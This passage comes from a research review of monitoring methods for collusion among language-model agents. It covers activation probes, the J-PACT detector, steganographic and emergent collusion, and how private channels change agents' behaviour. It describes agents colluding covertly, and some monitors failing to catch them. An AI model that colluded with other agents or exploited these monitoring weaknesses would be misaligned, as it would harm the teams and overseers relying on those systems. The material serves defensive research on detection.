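The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. On Core, the best methods reached 1.00 for every model. The table shows the best and worst of the five methods on the new tasks.

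| Model | Transfer, best and worst | Stego, best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 and 0.73 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 and 0.48 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 and 0.58 | 1.00 and 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 and 0.56 | 0.99 and 0.40 |

The Stego results are impressive because the conversations contained so little evidence of collusion. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs, even when given examples of collusion from Core. But the best detection method differed between models and tasks, and an operator without labelled examples would not know which one to use.

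Transfer was also much harder to detect at the low false-alarm rates that a working monitor needs. With Llama, the best method caught 38 per cent of collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Because there were only 36 control runs, a single false alarm would give a rate of almost 3 per cent, so the 38 per cent is in effect the share caught with no false alarms. In groups of eight Qwen agents, the best method's AUROC on Transfer was 0.64 with two colluders, 0.71 with three and 0.74 with four, while Stego remained almost perfectly detectable.

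### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

In NARCBench's collusion runs, every colluder and no honest agent is instructed to collude. The instruction is part of the model's input, so a probe could score well by responding to the instruction alone. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding honest groups that look collusive. Some agents receive the collusion instruction with a note saying they have decided not to go along, and then refuse. Others coordinate in private for an honest reason. In other groups, agents openly prefer the option colluders would push, or face open pressure to choose it because of cost.

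Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions with Qwen3-14B, in groups of three to eight agents, and compared three probes. The first follows Rose and colleagues' method. The second adds the look-alike groups to the training data as honest examples. The third is trained on agents that all received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude, so it cannot rely on the instruction.

| Test | Rose and colleagues' method | Trained with look-alikes | Trained on free choices |
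|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, AUROC | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 19%, or 45% with more honest examples |

The first probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers. The second relied mostly on the text of the prompt. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages and rescored the same public messages. It also flagged 59 per cent of runs in which the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

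Removing text gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop but probably not all of it, since the third probe still scored 0.73 after the same change. In repetitions with two other models and a code-review task, the second probe kept somewhat more of its accuracy, scoring 0.75 to 0.80. The agents' decisions therefore affect their activations, but much less than the original scores suggest. The third probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had coordinated in private.

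Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in their reconstruction of AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. The reconstruction flagged 88 per cent of the agents that colluded and 85 per cent of those that refused.

They also warn against scoring a run after the vote, because a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option then reaches an AUROC of 0.990. They say NARCBench's Core has this problem. Rose and colleagues are inconsistent about this, describing the Core activations as taken from the three discussion rounds in one appendix and from the final recommendation in another.

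### Comparing agents without labelled examples

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no examples of collusion, so it cannot learn from them to recognise an instruction to collude. It looks for ideas that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. It uses the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it writes them.

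In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the activations of 86 of 100 colluders just before they replied, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions.

The detector, J-PACT, does not depend on a list of suspicious words. Let zᵢ be a word's share of agent i's translated activations. For agents i and j, the method calculates

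√(zᵢzⱼ) − the average of √(zᵢzₖ) and √(zⱼzₖ) over every other agent k,

and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a word's share is 0.09 for the first agent, 0.04 for the second, 0.01 for the third and 0 for the fourth. The first two agents have √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06 in common. Their average with the outsiders is (0.03 + 0 + 0.02 + 0) / 4 = 0.0125, so the result is 0.0475. J-PACT averages such results over words, layers and rounds, and gives each run the score of its highest-scoring pair.

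Averaged over four models, J-PACT's AUROC was 0.92 on Core and 0.99 on Stego, compared with 0.99 and 1.00 for NARCBench's probes. On Transfer, it was only 0.52, compared with 0.73 for the probes. Molinari and Bettineschi explain that J-PACT assumes honest agents have the same role. In Transfer, two honest agents may share ideas because their jobs are similar.

J-PACT may also respond to the instruction to collude, since both colluders receive related prompts. NARCBench has no honest pairs that share a private plan, so these results cannot rule this out. The method would also not suit most of the pricing markets. It needs agents that run on the same model, unlike those in Lee's mixed markets, and it needs outsiders for comparison. A market with two sellers has no outsiders, and if every seller in a larger market colludes, no pair stands out.

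### Tests on collusion that nobody requested

Rose and colleagues also applied their probes to an environment from Shi, Zhang and Yang's *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of their messages, so neither receives enough information to check the other's work properly, but sometimes they accept it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds.

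The table compares the results for Qwen3 probes that had seen only instructed collusion in training.

| Method | Instructed: Transfer | Instructed: Stego | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted concatenation | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Activation alignment | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Deception split | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Peak suspicion | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

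The three methods that did best on Transfer fell to chance. All three depend entirely on the direction that separates instructed colluders from honest agents, so this drop is expected if that direction mostly reflects the instruction to collude. The two methods that use full activations did better, but 0.73 is the best of five results and is far too low for a reliable alarm.

The labels are also uncertain. An agent that accepts work it cannot check may be colluding or showing poor judgement, and Rose and colleagues say they cannot yet tell which. Deception split has a further disadvantage here, because two colluding agents may have similar scores.

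Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on episodes released by Shi and colleagues. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. In Rose and colleagues' runs, a language model found openly stated collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The two results come from different sets of episodes, and Rose and colleagues checked only the agents' justifications and reflections. Neither result shows whether text monitors work better than probes on emergent collusion in general.

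Another experiment by Mohsin and Rahman comes closer to learned collusion. They fine-tuned a model on the replies of instructed colluders, with the instruction removed, so that it pursued the collusive goal although no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with look-alikes separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold set on instructed collusion, it flagged all the collusive runs but also 21 per cent of the honest ones. The probe trained on free choices gave no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the collusive runs.

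These results show that a probe can respond to collusion even when the prompt contains no instruction to collude. But the model had learned to collude by imitating instructed colluders, so the probe may have been responding to traces of their replies. Agents that learn to collude from reward, such as the trading agents, would have no such replies to imitate.

### What agents say and what they do

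Nakamura and colleagues compare agents' messages with their actions. In Colosseum, teams divide tasks such as software repairs or hospital transfers, and the researchers can calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have gained by changing only its own action. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders, so it is high when the suspects do well compared with the rest. Separately, a language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

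Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. They tested 19 models, with and without an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward.

| Change after adding a private channel | No instruction | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

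Any increase in coalition advantage counts as collusion, however small, whereas the message rating has to rise by a full point. This difference may partly explain why, without an instruction, the actions seem to show collusion far more often than the messages do. The count of 11 out of 19 models is also weak evidence of emergent collusion on its own. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would still rise about a third of the time. The count of 15 for instructed pairs is much harder to attribute to chance, since 15 or more would rise only about 1 per cent of the time.

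Nakamura and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, in which agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose actions that did not carry out the plan. They call this "collusion on paper". Across models, coalition advantage and message ratings had a slightly negative correlation (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it), so neither measure can substitute for the other.

The private channel may also help two agents just by letting them communicate more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of secrecy. In one of their examples without an instruction, an agent tells its partner which task it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Such a message could improve the pair's results without any intention to harm the team, so a monitor would have to check whether the other agents lost anything.
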